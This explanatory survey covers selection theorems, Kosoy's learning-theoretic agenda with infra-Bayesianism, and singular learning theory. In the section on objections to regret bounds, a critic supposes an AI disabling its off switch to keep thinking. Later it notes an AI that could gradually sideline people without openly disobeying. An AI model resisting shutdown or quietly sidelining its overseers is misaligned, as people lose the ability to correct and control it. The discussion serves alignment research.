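The idea of the proof is that if two sets of readings imply different probabilities, some possible order makes a different course best for each, so the navigator needs different notes. If they imply the same probabilities, no order makes it useful to tell them apart, and a second note would be wasted. There is therefore exactly one note for each set of probabilities.

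In this theorem the structure is inside the system, but partly because the theorem assumes a separate component M through which all the early information has to pass. Wentworth calls this bottleneck somewhat artificial, and the theorem contains no explicit selection process. Having one note for each set of probabilities also doesn't mean that the note lists them, since it could just be a code word. *Some Existing Selection Theorems* calls the result an "explicit Bayesian world model", which is a stronger claim than the equivalence the theorem provides.

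Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, repair the original claim in a different way. They point out that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with apparently no model in them, but prove that an observer can still interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs that it updates as it senses the world. The model in their theorem is part of the observer's interpretation, so an engineer could not use the theorem to decide which part of a network to inspect.

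### What competence reveals about an agent's world model

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt's *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024) proves, without needing a bottleneck, that if an agent does nearly as well as possible under a wide range of changes to its environment, its policies contain an approximate causal model of that environment. A causal model describes what would happen if someone intervened, as well as which things usually occur together.

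Suppose an agent decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella, and low barometer readings usually come before rain. If someone jams the needle at "storm" and the agent still does well, it must have stopped relying on the needle, so its policy treats the needle as a sign of rain and not a cause. In the proof, researchers can also infer probabilities by mixing changes to the environment. Suppose the agent scores 1 when its choice matches the weather and 0 otherwise. Researchers tell it that rain is certain with probability q, and that otherwise the day has some unknown chance p of rain. They raise q until the agent starts taking the umbrella, which happens when the total chance of rain reaches 0.5. If it switches at q = 0.375, then 0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5, so p is 0.2.

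The proof shows that someone who knew the agent's policy under every change could calculate the causal model from that policy, but it doesn't identify a part of the agent that stores the model. Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables it is trying to predict, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather.

Richens, David Abel and colleagues (2025) studied agents that act over many steps and change their surroundings in *General Agents Contain World Models*. Suppose a robot skids on 30% of its trips across an icy patch. Researchers ask it to cross 100 times and to commit in advance to either at most k skids or more than k. A competent robot commits to "more than k" when k is 10 and to "at most k" when k is 50. It switches near 30, so researchers can infer the 30% skid rate from its choices without measuring the ice. Repeating this for every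 state, action and possible next state recovers the whole table of transition probabilities.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, extended this result. The NeuroAgents Lab, which Nayebi leads at Carnegie Mellon University, lists the paper for UAI 2026, a conference on uncertainty in AI. Richens and colleagues had required a deterministic agent that does well on every goal. Nayebi allows the agent to act randomly and limits only its average regret, the fraction of the best achievable success rate that it gives up. For n attempts and average regret δ, one version of his bound on the average error in the recovered probabilities is about

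1.73/√n + 1.5δ

plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With 100 attempts the first term is 0.17, and with 10,000 it is 0.017. Long tasks therefore reveal much more than short ones. An agent that cares only about its next step doesn't need an accurate model at all.

The word "contain" in the 2025 title needs some care. The proof uses a number of test goals that grows with the number of attempts, the number of actions and the square of the number of states. For 100 attempts, 10 actions and 1,000 states, that is on the order of a billion goals. A table with the right answer to each goal would pass, and researchers could recover the transition probabilities from it, although few people would call the table a world model. Such a table could fit in a large modern network, which has many billions of parameters. With a million states, there would be about a million billion goals, and a network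 that did well on all of them would probably contain something more compact than a table, though the theorem doesn't prove this.

The recovered model gives the chance of a skid if the robot brakes and the chance if it doesn't. Different causal mechanisms can produce the same two chances, so the model can't generally determine whether braking would have prevented a particular skid.

### When the agent has to remember

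So far, the agent could see the full state of its environment. When it can't, different hidden states may look identical to it, and researchers can no longer calculate the transition probabilities from its choices in the same way. Nayebi proves a different result for this case, and this one is about the agent's internals.

A robot arrives at a doorway and has to bet on whether a charger is behind it. Two routes lead to doorways that look exactly the same, but the charger is there with probability 0.9 on one route and 0.1 on the other. If the robot's memory is in the same state after both routes, it has to bet the same way both times. It then wins half its bets on average, when it could have won 90%, so its regret is about 44%. Any robot with lower regret on this pair must have a memory that distinguishes the routes.

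Nayebi defines memory as whatever the agent keeps from its history and uses in its choices, so the theorem shows that a distinction exists inside the agent, but not how or where the agent encodes it. It also doesn't show how confident the agent is, since the agent bets on the charger whether its probability is 0.6 or 0.9. To recover the probability, Nayebi has the agent choose between the bet and a lottery with a known chance of winning, and varies that chance until the agent switches. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05.

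Another of his results resembles the natural abstraction hypothesis. If two agents do almost perfectly on the same tests, and neither remembers any distinction that the tests don't require, their memories are the same except for their labels. But this match comes from the shared tests, while Wentworth expects it to come from the structure of the world. Nayebi says that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make a distinction that its goals never test. On this account, an agent whose training never depended on telling a forest from a golf course need not represent the difference.

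### Broad peaks and modules

Wentworth most wants to know whether selected systems have separate parts for goals, world models and the search for plans, a question these results leave open. In *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* he argues that theorems about optimal behaviour probably won't answer it, because real selection can't find an excellent design if all the similar designs are terrible. Selection favours broad optima, where small changes to the design do little harm, and robust optima, which survive small changes in the environment.

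He thinks both kinds favour modular designs. If a module has many internal parameters but passes only a little information to the rest of the system, many changes inside it will leave its output the same. Simulations have also found that modular systems evolve when the goals they face vary in a modular way, although Wentworth knew of no general theorem explaining this. Steiner suggested that evolution may favour modules because they let a small mutation make a large but useful change, such as an extra body segment.

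One of Wentworth's arguments has a mistake. For a design with two parameters, he measures the breadth of a peak by ac − b², where a and c are the curvatures along each parameter and b is the strength of their interaction. Because interaction makes this quantity smaller, he concludes that the peak is broadest when the parameters interact little. But a smaller value means a broader peak. If a and c are both 1, the area near the top is proportional to 1/√(1 − b²), so an interaction of 0.9 makes it more than twice as large as it would be with no interaction. The argument about changes inside modules doesn't depend on this calculation.

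### Doubts about the program

About two years after the original post, Thomas Kwa commented that he had seen little research on selection theorems. He also thought that related work on inductive bias (why a learner arrives at one solution rather than another) had found no good applications. He suggested that the problem might have been too hard for the field at the time. The papers from 2024 to 2026 partly address his concerns, and Nayebi cites three more from 2026, by Santiago Cifuentes, by Khimya Khetarpal and colleagues, and by Alfred Harwood, Jose Faustino and Alex Altair. But the results by Richens, Nayebi and their colleagues are all about world models, and in each the researchers supply the goals. They add very little about what kind of thing human values are, which Wentworth thought was the most important use of selection theorems.

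The reviewer DragonGod was enthusiastic about the program but thought its best-known theorems assume too much. Coherence theorems require preferences that are complete, never change and don't depend on how the agent reached its present situation. Human preferences have none of these properties. Wentworth agrees about the existing theorems. He told Shah that people lack a utility function because the theorems' hidden assumptions don't hold for them, and he hopes better assumptions will make the same style of argument work. Nayebi's paper is some evidence that this is possible, since it drops two strong assumptions from earlier work and still reaches a similar conclusion.

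DragonGod's deeper worry was that the systems that matter may not be agents. A language model trained only to predict text doesn't fit the usual picture of an agent, and calling a calculator an agent doesn't help predict what it will do. DragonGod therefore wanted theorems about whatever an optimisation process produces, including trained models, brains and sorting algorithms.

Wentworth doesn't entirely assume that selection produces agents. His list of questions includes whether a selected system has well-defined goals or a world model at all. He also gives a reason to expect agents. Following the paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*, he argues that more varied environments should favour systems that search for plans. Suppose a system has to find the best of 1,024 delivery routes, which means halving the options ten times. If the roads never change, training can do all ten halvings in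 advance, and the finished system only has to follow the route. If different roads close every morning, the system has to do some of the searching itself once it detects the closures. The argument is informal, and Wentworth listed a full formal version among the research still to do. Numerical measures of agency also address whether selected systems are agents, but they start from the finished system and score how strongly its behaviour looks like the pursuit of a goal.

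## The learning-theoretic agenda: first build a mathematics of bounded agents

Research on selection theorems studies what a process such as training produces. Vanessa Kosoy instead starts from a definition of an ideal agent and asks how closely an agent with limited time and memory can approach it. She prioritizes this foundational work over designing particular alignment methods.

Besides citing the value of proofs and the limits of experiments, she argues in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that a theory helps even people who never calculate with it. For example, an engineer who knows what heat, work and entropy are will reason better about an engine, even informally.

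These are reasons to want some theory. Kosoy uses a dilemma to argue that it must be a general theory of agents. The dilemma applies to any basic feature of intelligent agency that nobody understands, such as how an agent learns about a world too complicated for it to model. An AI that lacks the feature is probably too weak to protect humanity from unaligned AIs. If an AI has the feature, its designers don't understand why or how, and the AI is probably unaligned, because alignment is a small target and designers are likely to miss it when they can't explain part of how their AI works.

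The second half of the dilemma is easier to doubt. Engineers control many things that they can't fully explain, and anyone who thinks a system can behave well despite a few gaps in understanding will reject this half. The argument also makes every basic question about agency a prerequisite, so it doesn't help researchers choose among them. This troubles Kosoy less because she thinks researchers can work on many of the questions in parallel.

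### Five problems with AIXI

Kosoy lists several defects of AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, including that it is uncomputable and concerned only with its own observations. Another problem is that AIXI's good average performance over all the environments it considers doesn't guarantee good results in the one it is actually in.

It also looks for the simplest account of its own inputs, whereas physicists look for simple laws about particles and fields. An equation for the colours on someone's retina would be very complicated. Kosoy's response to this privileged viewpoint is a theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism. Finally, a definition of the ideal agent doesn't help anyone recognise which real systems are agents or what goals they have, so she also works on a measure of agency. She lists Wentworth's selection theorems as related work on this problem.

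Unlike Wentworth, she doesn't count expected utility among the defects. She is unconvinced by the claim that humans have no utility function. People who learn that they have chosen irrationally usually choose differently afterwards, which suggests that the mistake came from limited time or information rather than from their preferences. She keeps expected utility mainly because so much successful theory depends on it, including game theory and control theory. She would change her mind if someone showed her a better alternative, or a concrete problem that required one.

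### Limited computation

If AIXI considered only programs that run quickly, it would be computable, but usually still far too slow to be practical. Theorists have efficient methods for some Markov decision processes (MDPs), which are worlds where the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. But these methods take longer the more states there are, and a realistic world has far too many. A room with 100 objects, each in one of two places, has 2^100 states, or about 10^30.

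The methods also usually give simple hypotheses no extra weight, and they assume that the agent can recover from any mistake. Without that assumption, even approximating the best plan is NP-hard, so most computer scientists would expect no algorithm to do it quickly in every case. The problem is this hard even when the agent has only a few hypotheses and none of them involves chance. Kosoy is therefore looking for a prior that favours simple hypotheses, covers realistic worlds and still allows fast planning.

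### Guarantees for the actual environment

Regret is the reward a learner loses compared with the best policy for its actual environment, and a regret bound is a limit on that loss. Suppose the best policy earns 1 point a turn, and a theorem guarantees that a learner's regret after T turns is at most √T. The learner then loses at most 10 points over 100 turns, or 0.1 a turn, and at most 100 points over 10,000 turns, or 0.01 a turn. Whenever the bound grows more slowly than T, the learner's average reward approaches the best possible, and the bound shows how fast.

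Kosoy needs such bounds for alignment because an AI meant to learn human values has to learn them in a practical amount of time. She also takes human history as a hint that the bounds exist, since evolution selected people for gathering berries and escaping lions, yet they turned out to be able to design rockets.

A trap is a state whose harm the agent can never undo. Kosoy's example has two possible environments. In one, action A leads permanently to a good state and action B leads permanently to a bad one. In the other, the results are reversed. Suppose the good state gives a reward of 1 per turn, the bad state gives 0, and the agent has to choose on its first turn. It learns which environment it is in only after it can no longer change the outcome. If it chooses A with probability p, its expected regret after T turns is (1 − p)T in the environment where A is good, and pT in the other.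 Whatever p is, one of these is at least T/2, so no regret bound that grows more slowly than T can cover both environments.

Kosoy sees this as a flaw in the guarantee, not the agent. If the evidence favours A, an agent that chooses A has done nothing wrong, even if A turns out to be the trap. Traps are more common when there are other agents, because those agents have memories. For example, a robot that has lost a customer's trust can't return to the state before it lost that trust.

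Researchers can recover a bound by adding assumptions. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the AI can hand any decision to a human, who never enters a trap and sometimes takes the best action. The AI learns from the human's decisions which actions are safe, and delegates less over time. Another approach gives the agent a few actions known to be safe and lets it discover more by exploring those. Theorists then compare it only with policies that use the actions it could have discovered. With a rich prior, though, the agent can identify new safe actions only approximately.

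Even in a world without traps, the bound on regret may grow steeply with the amount of information the agent has to learn and the time it takes to get from one state to another. Kosoy's example is a computer terminal with an n-bit password, which the agent types one bit at a time. After a wrong password the agent starts again, so no mistake is permanent. After the right one it can collect rewards for as long as it likes.

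The agent has n bits to learn, and the reward is n keystrokes away. A wrong password reveals only that it is wrong, so an agent that tries the possibilities one by one needs about 2^(n−1) attempts on average, which is about 500,000 for 20 bits and about 550 billion for 40. Doubling the information from 20 bits to 40 therefore multiplies the attempts by about a million, so any bound that covers these games has to grow exponentially with the information.

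### When no hypothesis is true

In the examples so far, the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. A real agent has to compute with its hypotheses, so they must be much simpler than the world, which contains the agent itself. Learning theorists call a situation nonrealizable when none of the hypotheses is true.

Bayes' rule can go badly wrong when all of an agent's hypotheses are false. Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 20% of the time or 70% of the time, and thinks them equally likely. The coin is actually fair. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the agent favours the 70% hypothesis by about 800,000 to 1, because 70% is closer to the true rate. It will now pay 0.65 for a bet that pays 1 on heads, and lose 0.15 each time on average. Further tosses will make it more certain, so it will keep losing at the same rate.

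The problem is worse when agents model each other. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob predicts Alice by simulating her, Alice's simulation has to contain a simulation of Alice, and so on forever. Even AIXI has this problem. It considers every computable environment, but AIXI itself isn't computable, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains another AIXI.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found a partial solution using reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about what programs with access to the same device will do. Many such oracles are possible, and every agent has to use the same one. In practice, somebody would have to design all the agents to be compatible, which would be hard to arrange if the agents were rivals.

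### Infra-Bayesian planning

Infra-Bayesianism is Kosoy and Alexander Appel's main response to nonrealizability. A hypothesis in their theory is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges each action by the worst distribution in the set. If K is the set, the agent chooses the action a that maximises

min over P in K of E_P[reward of a]

where E_P is the expected value under the distribution P.

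Suppose the agent's hypothesis is that a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.4 and 0.7. It can accept a sure payment of 0.45 or a bet that pays 1 on heads. A Bayesian who spread probability evenly over that range would give heads a probability of 0.55 and take the bet. The infra-Bayesian agent values the bet at 0.4, its worst-case expected payoff, and takes the sure payment.

A second bet, which pays 1 on tails, looks even less attractive because its worst case is only 0.3. But the agent could toss its own fair coin to choose between the two bets. It would then win half the time whatever the first coin's bias, which is better than 0.45. In her master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) notes that choosing at random can improve an agent's worst case, whereas a Bayesian always has a fixed choice at least as good as randomizing.

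The thesis also connects the theory to the Ellsberg paradox, an experiment with two urns. One has 50 red balls and 50 black, and the other has 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. People usually offer less for a bet on the unknown urn, whichever colour they bet on. No prior explains this, because a Bayesian who gives red less than a 50% chance must give black more. An agent whose hypothesis is that 40% to 60% of the balls in the unknown urn are red would value a bet that pays $100 at $40 on that urn and $50 on the other, for either colour.

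Sets help with nonrealizability because a hypothesis no longer has to describe everything. One example in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) is a household robot that can predict its own movements and the behaviour of objects fairly well, but not what people will do, especially once they start reacting to it. Its hypothesis can therefore give exact probabilities for the objects and a wide range for the people. The hypothesis is true as long as the real probabilities stay within the set, even if they change every day. The agent still needs at least one true hypothesis.

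Worst-case planning makes learning from evidence harder. An urn has 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Someone draws a ball, and the agent wins if it is yellow. If it isn't, the agent learns this and can still win by correctly guessing whether the ball is red or black. Before the draw, the plan to guess black wins with probability exactly 2/3. The plan to guess red might win with probability only 1/3, so the agent plans to guess black.

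It then learns that the ball isn't yellow. If it applies Bayes' rule separately to each possible mixture, black could have a probability of zero, since there might be no black balls, while red has a probability of at least 1/3. It therefore switches to red and abandons a plan it had good reason to make.

The infra-Bayesian rule avoids this by remembering how much each mixture was worth in the branch that didn't happen. If there are no black balls there are 60 yellow ones, and the agent had a 2/3 chance of winning before it had to guess. With this credit included, guessing black is worth 2/3 under every mixture, and the agent keeps to its plan. Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write each member of the set as a probability distribution μ with a weight λ and an offset b. Its value for a reward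 f is

λ × E_μ[f] + b

and the offset is where the agent stores the credit.

### What Kosoy and Appel have proved

Kosoy's thesis is about bandit problems, in which an agent chooses one of several options, called arms, in each round and sees the outcome. In the standard problem, each arm has a fixed but unknown probability distribution. In Kosoy's version, each arm has a fixed but unknown set of distributions, and an adversary may choose a different one from the set in every round.

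One of Kosoy's examples is a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights every morning. On average the same number of people drive out of a residential area each day, so the agent can learn that number. Some go to the beach and some to the cinema, depending on the weather, the films and the lights. Nobody can predict the split, so the adversary controls it. Kosoy proves that the agent's regret after N days is at most √N, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

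Her algorithm is optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about everything the hypothesis leaves open. It keeps every hypothesis consistent with the data and picks the one whose best arm has the highest guaranteed reward. It then pulls that arm until it has enough data to rule out a substantial part of the remaining hypotheses.

The theorem depends on four assumptions. Hypotheses may restrict only the average outcome, and only through linear equations. The reward must be a convex function of the outcome that doesn't change too steeply. A fixed number of parameters must describe all the hypotheses linearly. The requirement for equations is quite restrictive. It excludes the coin that lands heads with a probability between 0.4 and 0.7, if the agent sees only the tosses, because that hypothesis is a pair of inequalities. Kosoy found that simple bandits with inequalities often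 have poor regret bounds.

Her definition of regret is also weaker than the usual one for problems with an adversary. She compares the agent's reward with what it could have guaranteed if it had known the sets, whereas most theorists compare it with the reward of the best single arm in hindsight.

In April 2025, Appel and Kosoy published a more general theory. They measure how badly a class of hypotheses forces an agent to choose between earning rewards and gathering information. Suppose the agent acts on a forecast, and its actions hardly distinguish that forecast from some hypotheses, with a difference of only about ε. The measure is roughly the reward the agent risks losing if one of those hypotheses is true. If the measure shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and the agent can make good enough forecasts, its regret after T rounds grows no faster than T^p for some p below 1. If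 the measure shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can achieve such a bound.

The forecasts come from a simulated betting market with a bettor for each hypothesis. A bettor whose hypothesis is true makes money whenever the market's forecast is far from it. The algorithm sets odds that keep the bettors' total wealth from ever growing, so the forecast can't stay far from a true hypothesis for long. An extra bettor always bets on low rewards to stop the forecasts from becoming too optimistic.

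Appel and Kosoy used this method to improve the best known regret bound for a standard kind of repeated task with finitely many states. The earlier bound grew as T^(2/3), where T is the number of attempts, and theirs grows as √T. For a million attempts, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000, ignoring factors that depend on the size of the task.

The algorithm isn't computationally efficient, however, so it leaves the problem of limited computation unsolved. Every attempt also begins in the same state, so no mistake can lower the reward that the agent can guarantee. The theorem deals with nonrealizability by leaving out traps, the mistakes that matter most for safety.

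Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, applies a similar idea to pure prediction. A forecaster may name several possible outcomes, but makes a mistake if it includes one that the true rule excludes. Suppose the true rule is that rain or sunshine follows fog, and snow never does. "Rain or sunshine" is then a correct forecast after fog, while "rain, sunshine or snow" is a mistake even if it rains. Kosoy proves that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the lowest possible number of mistakes in N rounds always either stays constant or grows in proportion to √N or N, depending on the forecaster's hypotheses.

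Nearly all this work is theoretical, but Aryal and colleagues have built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian learning agent. They tested it on a bandit problem with uncertainty that the agent couldn't express as probabilities, and its worst-case regret was lower than that of ordinary reinforcement learning agents.

They also tried Newcomb's problem. An accurate predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone and leave a second box containing $1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent took only the closed box and earned more than agents that use classical decision theories. Both problems are tiny, with no states for the agent to move between. It isn't surprising that an agent designed for the worst case does well on them. The experiment is better evidence that people can implement the mathematics than that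 the resulting program would be useful.

### CORAL's three areas

Kosoy leads research at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) and is doing the same work for her doctorate at the Technion in Israel. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, her application for funding to hire a third researcher, names her and Appel as the team and puts the past year's spending at about $400,000. She lists three main areas of research.

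Compositional learning theory is about worlds made of simpler parts, like the room with 100 objects. If the objects don't affect each other, an agent can learn 100 small models instead of one model with 10^30 states. Kosoy hopes a general theory of such structure will show how learners can need exponentially less data and computation. It might also explain why deep learning generalises as it does, or lead to competing algorithms with stronger guarantees.

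Metacognitive agents can run programs and observe the results, as well as act on the outside world. They can therefore learn about computations as they learn about anything else. A chess player, for example, might come to believe, without searching every line of play, that a certain kind of position is usually lost. Scott Garrabrant's logical induction, an earlier theory from MIRI, also assigns probabilities to unproved mathematical claims. But it deals only with beliefs, and its guarantees hold in the limit, with no useful indication of how long the learning takes. Kosoy wants guarantees about how well the agent achieves its goals, and how quickly.

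She hopes that metacognition will help with traps. The outside world may be full of them, but running most programs does no lasting harm, so the agent can experiment freely with computations and use the results to plan more carefully. These experiments would make good plans easier to find. They wouldn't help in the example with actions A and B, where the agent has no evidence about which one is the trap and can't get any by thinking.

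The multi-agent work uses infra-Bayesianism to avoid an endless loop in which Alice simulates Bob simulating Alice. If Alice's hypothesis can limit what Bob might do and leave the rest open, she doesn't have to simulate him fully. Kosoy also wants to improve the theory of how several rational agents should behave toward each other.

### Objections to regret bounds

One sympathetic critic finds it odd that Kosoy's proofs hardly mention the failures that most worry alignment researchers, such as an AI disabling its off switch. Her approach deals with these indirectly. If disabling the switch would lead to a bad score, and a theorem guarantees a good score, then the AI won't disable it. The critic suspects this is too easy. If some learning algorithms tend to develop goals of their own, nobody will be able to prove a good regret bound for them without first dealing with that tendency, which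 is the hard part of alignment.

The critic also doubts that the algorithms Kosoy can analyse will ever be capable enough. An AI that does original research has to invent ideas as well as update the probabilities of hypotheses it already has. Updating looks safe because it involves no goals, but the critic thinks that to invent ideas the AI would have to pursue promising thoughts much as a player pursues a high score in a video game, and that it might then try to stop people from switching it off so that it could keep thinking. On this view, building a good enough prior is almost as hard as building safe AI.

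Kosoy replies that her theory isn't limited to algorithms that look Bayesian. She claims that every reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm has some natural prior relative to which its average regret vanishes in the long run. She thinks this is true of deep reinforcement learning too, although nobody can yet describe the prior or how fast the regret falls. Until someone can, the claim provides no assurance about any particular system. The claim is also partly a matter of definition, because she wouldn't call an algorithm reasonable if it failed this test.

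Metacognitive agents may better answer the worry about invention, since they have to learn which computations are worth running. But they depend on the assumption that running programs is nearly always harmless. People who think a sufficiently capable train of thought is itself dangerous will question that assumption.

Another complaint is that Kosoy's methods require unrealistically well-behaved humans. She accepts that they do at first, because she makes whatever assumptions she needs to find a solution, provided they preserve some of the core difficulty, and then relaxes them. An early method required a user whose most likely action was always the best one. Delegative reinforcement learning requires only that the user sometimes takes the best action and never enters a trap, and a later method relaxes this further.

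Planning for the worst can also be criticized as too pessimistic. If the coin in the betting example lands heads 60% of the time, an agent that takes the sure payment of 0.45 gives up an average of 0.15 per toss. Its regret is still zero under the infra-Bayesian definition, because its hypothesis didn't guarantee anything better.

Appel and Kosoy's theory has a reply to this, because a learner has many hypotheses and more than one can be true. Suppose the agent also has the hypothesis that heads has a probability of at least 0.55. If the true probability is 0.6, both hypotheses are true, and an algorithm with low regret on all its hypotheses has to earn about as much as the more favourable one guarantees. Taking 0.45 every time earns too little, so the algorithm has to learn to bet.

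The agent is therefore cautious only about what its best true hypothesis leaves open. If all its true hypotheses are vague, it will still be timid. The reply works best for an agent with many precise hypotheses that it can feasibly compute with, and Appel and Kosoy don't yet have an efficient algorithm for such an agent.

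## Singular learning theory: first explain how data shapes a trained network

Today's capable AI systems are neural networks, not systems built from the algorithms that Kosoy analyses. Developers align these networks mostly by choosing what to train them on. Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland and their colleagues at Timaeus therefore want to explain first how training data determines a network's internal structure, and how that structure determines what the network does.

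In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that most modern alignment methods work by changing the data. In fine-tuning, developers train a network further on examples of the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two answers, and training makes the network more likely to give the kind of answer they choose. With both methods, developers choose the examples but do not directly set the network's internal workings.

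They describe this as a chain. The data determine the loss landscape, which is the loss as a function of all the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The landscape steers learning. Learning builds internal structure, such as a group of components that work together on one task. That structure determines how the network generalises, meaning what it does in situations its training didn't cover.

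A task in Wang and Murfet's *Patterning* (2026) is ambiguous in the same way as the robot's training with red bins. A network learns to accept strings of brackets such as `(())` and reject strings such as `((()`. It might check that every bracket closes properly, or only that there are as many left brackets as right ones. The two rules give different answers only for strings such as `))((`, and the training data contain none of those. Both rules therefore score perfectly, and testing on more data of the same kind can't show which one a network has learned. Some networks trained on this task learn the first rule and some the second.

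Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider two objections. The first is that trial and error has worked so far and may continue to work. They reply with the steam-engine argument that Hoogland also makes, and extend it to nuclear reactors. The second is that networks may be too complicated to understand. They reply that fairly simple tools have already found interpretable structure in large language models, but they concede that it may not be possible to understand networks as well as safety requires.

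A sceptic could also say that the bracket problem is easily solved by adding strings like ))(( to the training data. That works only once someone has thought of those strings, and for a system that acts in the world, nobody can list every situation in which two rules would disagree. The case for first explaining how data shapes a trained network is therefore strongest for failures that nobody has anticipated.

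### Why neural networks are singular

Much of classical statistics assumes that a model is regular, meaning that different parameter values always give different predictions and any small change to the parameters has a detectable effect. With enough data, a Bayesian's beliefs about a regular model's parameters settle into a bell curve around one best setting.

Neural networks break this assumption. A simple model with the same problem predicts y = a × b × x. If the true slope is 6, then a = 2 and b = 3 fits perfectly, but so does every other point on the curve ab = 6, such as a = 1 and b = 6, and they all give the same predictions. Statisticians call such a model singular. In many neural networks, doubling the weights that lead into a neuron and halving those that lead out of it also leaves the output unchanged, and there are usually many less obvious ways to change the parameters without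 changing what the network does.

Watanabe's theory measures how much freedom of this kind a solution has. Take all the nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's loss, and let V(ε) be the volume they occupy. As ε becomes small, V shrinks roughly in proportion to

ε^λ

and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. Halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so Wang and Murfet describe λ as the number of bits needed to specify a setting that is twice as close to the best loss.

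Suppose there is one parameter w and the loss is w². The settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum lie between −√ε and √ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the valley is flatter at the bottom and λ is 1/4. If w has no effect on the loss, it adds nothing to λ. A regular model with d parameters has an LLC of d/2, so a regular model with two parameters has an LLC of 1. The model with slope ab also has two parameters, but its LLC is only 1/2 because the data constrain the product ab but not a and b separately. A solution with a low LLC is therefore simple in the sense that it needs few precisely set parameters.

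*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) also mentions that smooth changes of coordinates don't affect the LLC. Recording w in different units makes the valley look steeper or shallower, but the exponent stays the same.

### The free-energy formula

A Bayesian learner can treat every parameter setting as a hypothesis. After n samples, it gives a setting with average loss L a weight proportional to e^(−nL). Near a given solution, settings whose loss is more than about 1/n above the solution's have almost no weight left. The settings that still matter occupy a volume of about n^(−λ), so the whole neighbourhood has a weight of about e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of that weight is the free energy:

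F ≈ nL + λ log n

Watanabe proved a precise version of this formula, with further terms that grow more slowly. The learner favours the neighbourhood with the lowest free energy. The first term penalises inaccuracy and the second penalises complexity, but the first grows much faster as data accumulate.

Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.01 and an LLC of 5, while solution B has a loss of 0 and an LLC of 20. After 1,000 samples, A's free energy is 10 + 5 × 6.9, or about 45, and B's is 20 × 6.9, or about 138. The learner strongly prefers A even though B is more accurate. After 100,000 samples, A's free energy is about 1,058 and B's is about 230, so the learner strongly prefers B. The two are equal when

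n / log n = (20 − 5) / 0.01 = 1,500

which happens at about 14,000 samples.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suggest thinking of A as a simple but misaligned solution and B as the complicated one that the developers wanted. Even if the training data specify the right behaviour perfectly, a learner with limited data may settle on a simplification of it. Human values involve many special cases and subtle distinctions, so there may be many simplifications a learner could settle on.

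In the example, 14,000 samples are enough to fix the problem, which is very few by modern standards. But if A failed only in rare cases, its loss might be 0.000001 instead of 0.01, and the learner would prefer A until it had seen nearly 300 million samples. If both solutions have the same loss, as with the two bracket rules, the learner keeps preferring the simpler one however much data of the same kind it sees.

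The position paper also describes a risk that the formula doesn't cover, which is that some patterns in real data may be both easy to learn and dangerous. An AI that learns how often people make bad decisions might gradually sideline them without openly disobeying. Researchers have also found that current safety training is easy to undo, which is evidence that it makes only shallow changes to a network.

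### Estimating the LLC, and what can go wrong

Mathematicians can calculate the LLC exactly only for fairly simple models. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds, not exact values, for some of the solutions of quite small networks. For anything larger, researchers use a sampling method that Lau and colleagues developed. They start from a trained solution w*, draw many parameter settings from its neighbourhood, and calculate

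LLC estimate = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

The sampler draws settings with low loss more often, and a larger nβ strengthens this bias. A separate term pulls the samples towards w* so that they don't drift to another solution. Researchers usually draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which repeatedly takes a small step downhill on the loss and adds random noise.

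The one-parameter model with loss w² shows why this works. If nβ is 100 and the pull is negligible, the samples follow a bell curve and w² averages 0.005. Multiplying by 100 gives 0.5, the correct LLC. A parameter with no effect can vary without raising the loss, so it adds nothing to the estimate.

The method is less reliable in large networks. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested it on Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. With standard settings, the sampler moved each parameter by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the solution training had found. When they made the pull strong enough to prevent this, it overwhelmed the loss, and the estimate contained almost no information about the network.

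Their remedy is to change one component at a time and accept only samples that leave the predictions nearly unchanged. In the region those samples cover, the loss behaves almost exactly like a parabola in many dimensions. At one typical setting, the leading correction to the parabola changed the estimate by about 0.03%. So the estimate there mostly measured ordinary curvature, which researchers can calculate without singular learning theory.

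The estimate also kept growing as nβ increased. The curvatures in Pythia-1B range continuously from steep to nearly flat, so with each increase a few more directions count as constrained. An LLC estimate for a large network therefore means little as an absolute number, although comparisons at the same settings can still be informative.

### Learning in stages

The earliest language-model experiments used much smaller networks. Hoogland and colleagues trained a transformer of about 3 million parameters, using the same type of network that is behind modern language models. It had two layers, each with eight attention heads, which are components that move information from earlier words in a text to later ones. They trained it for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a large collection of text.

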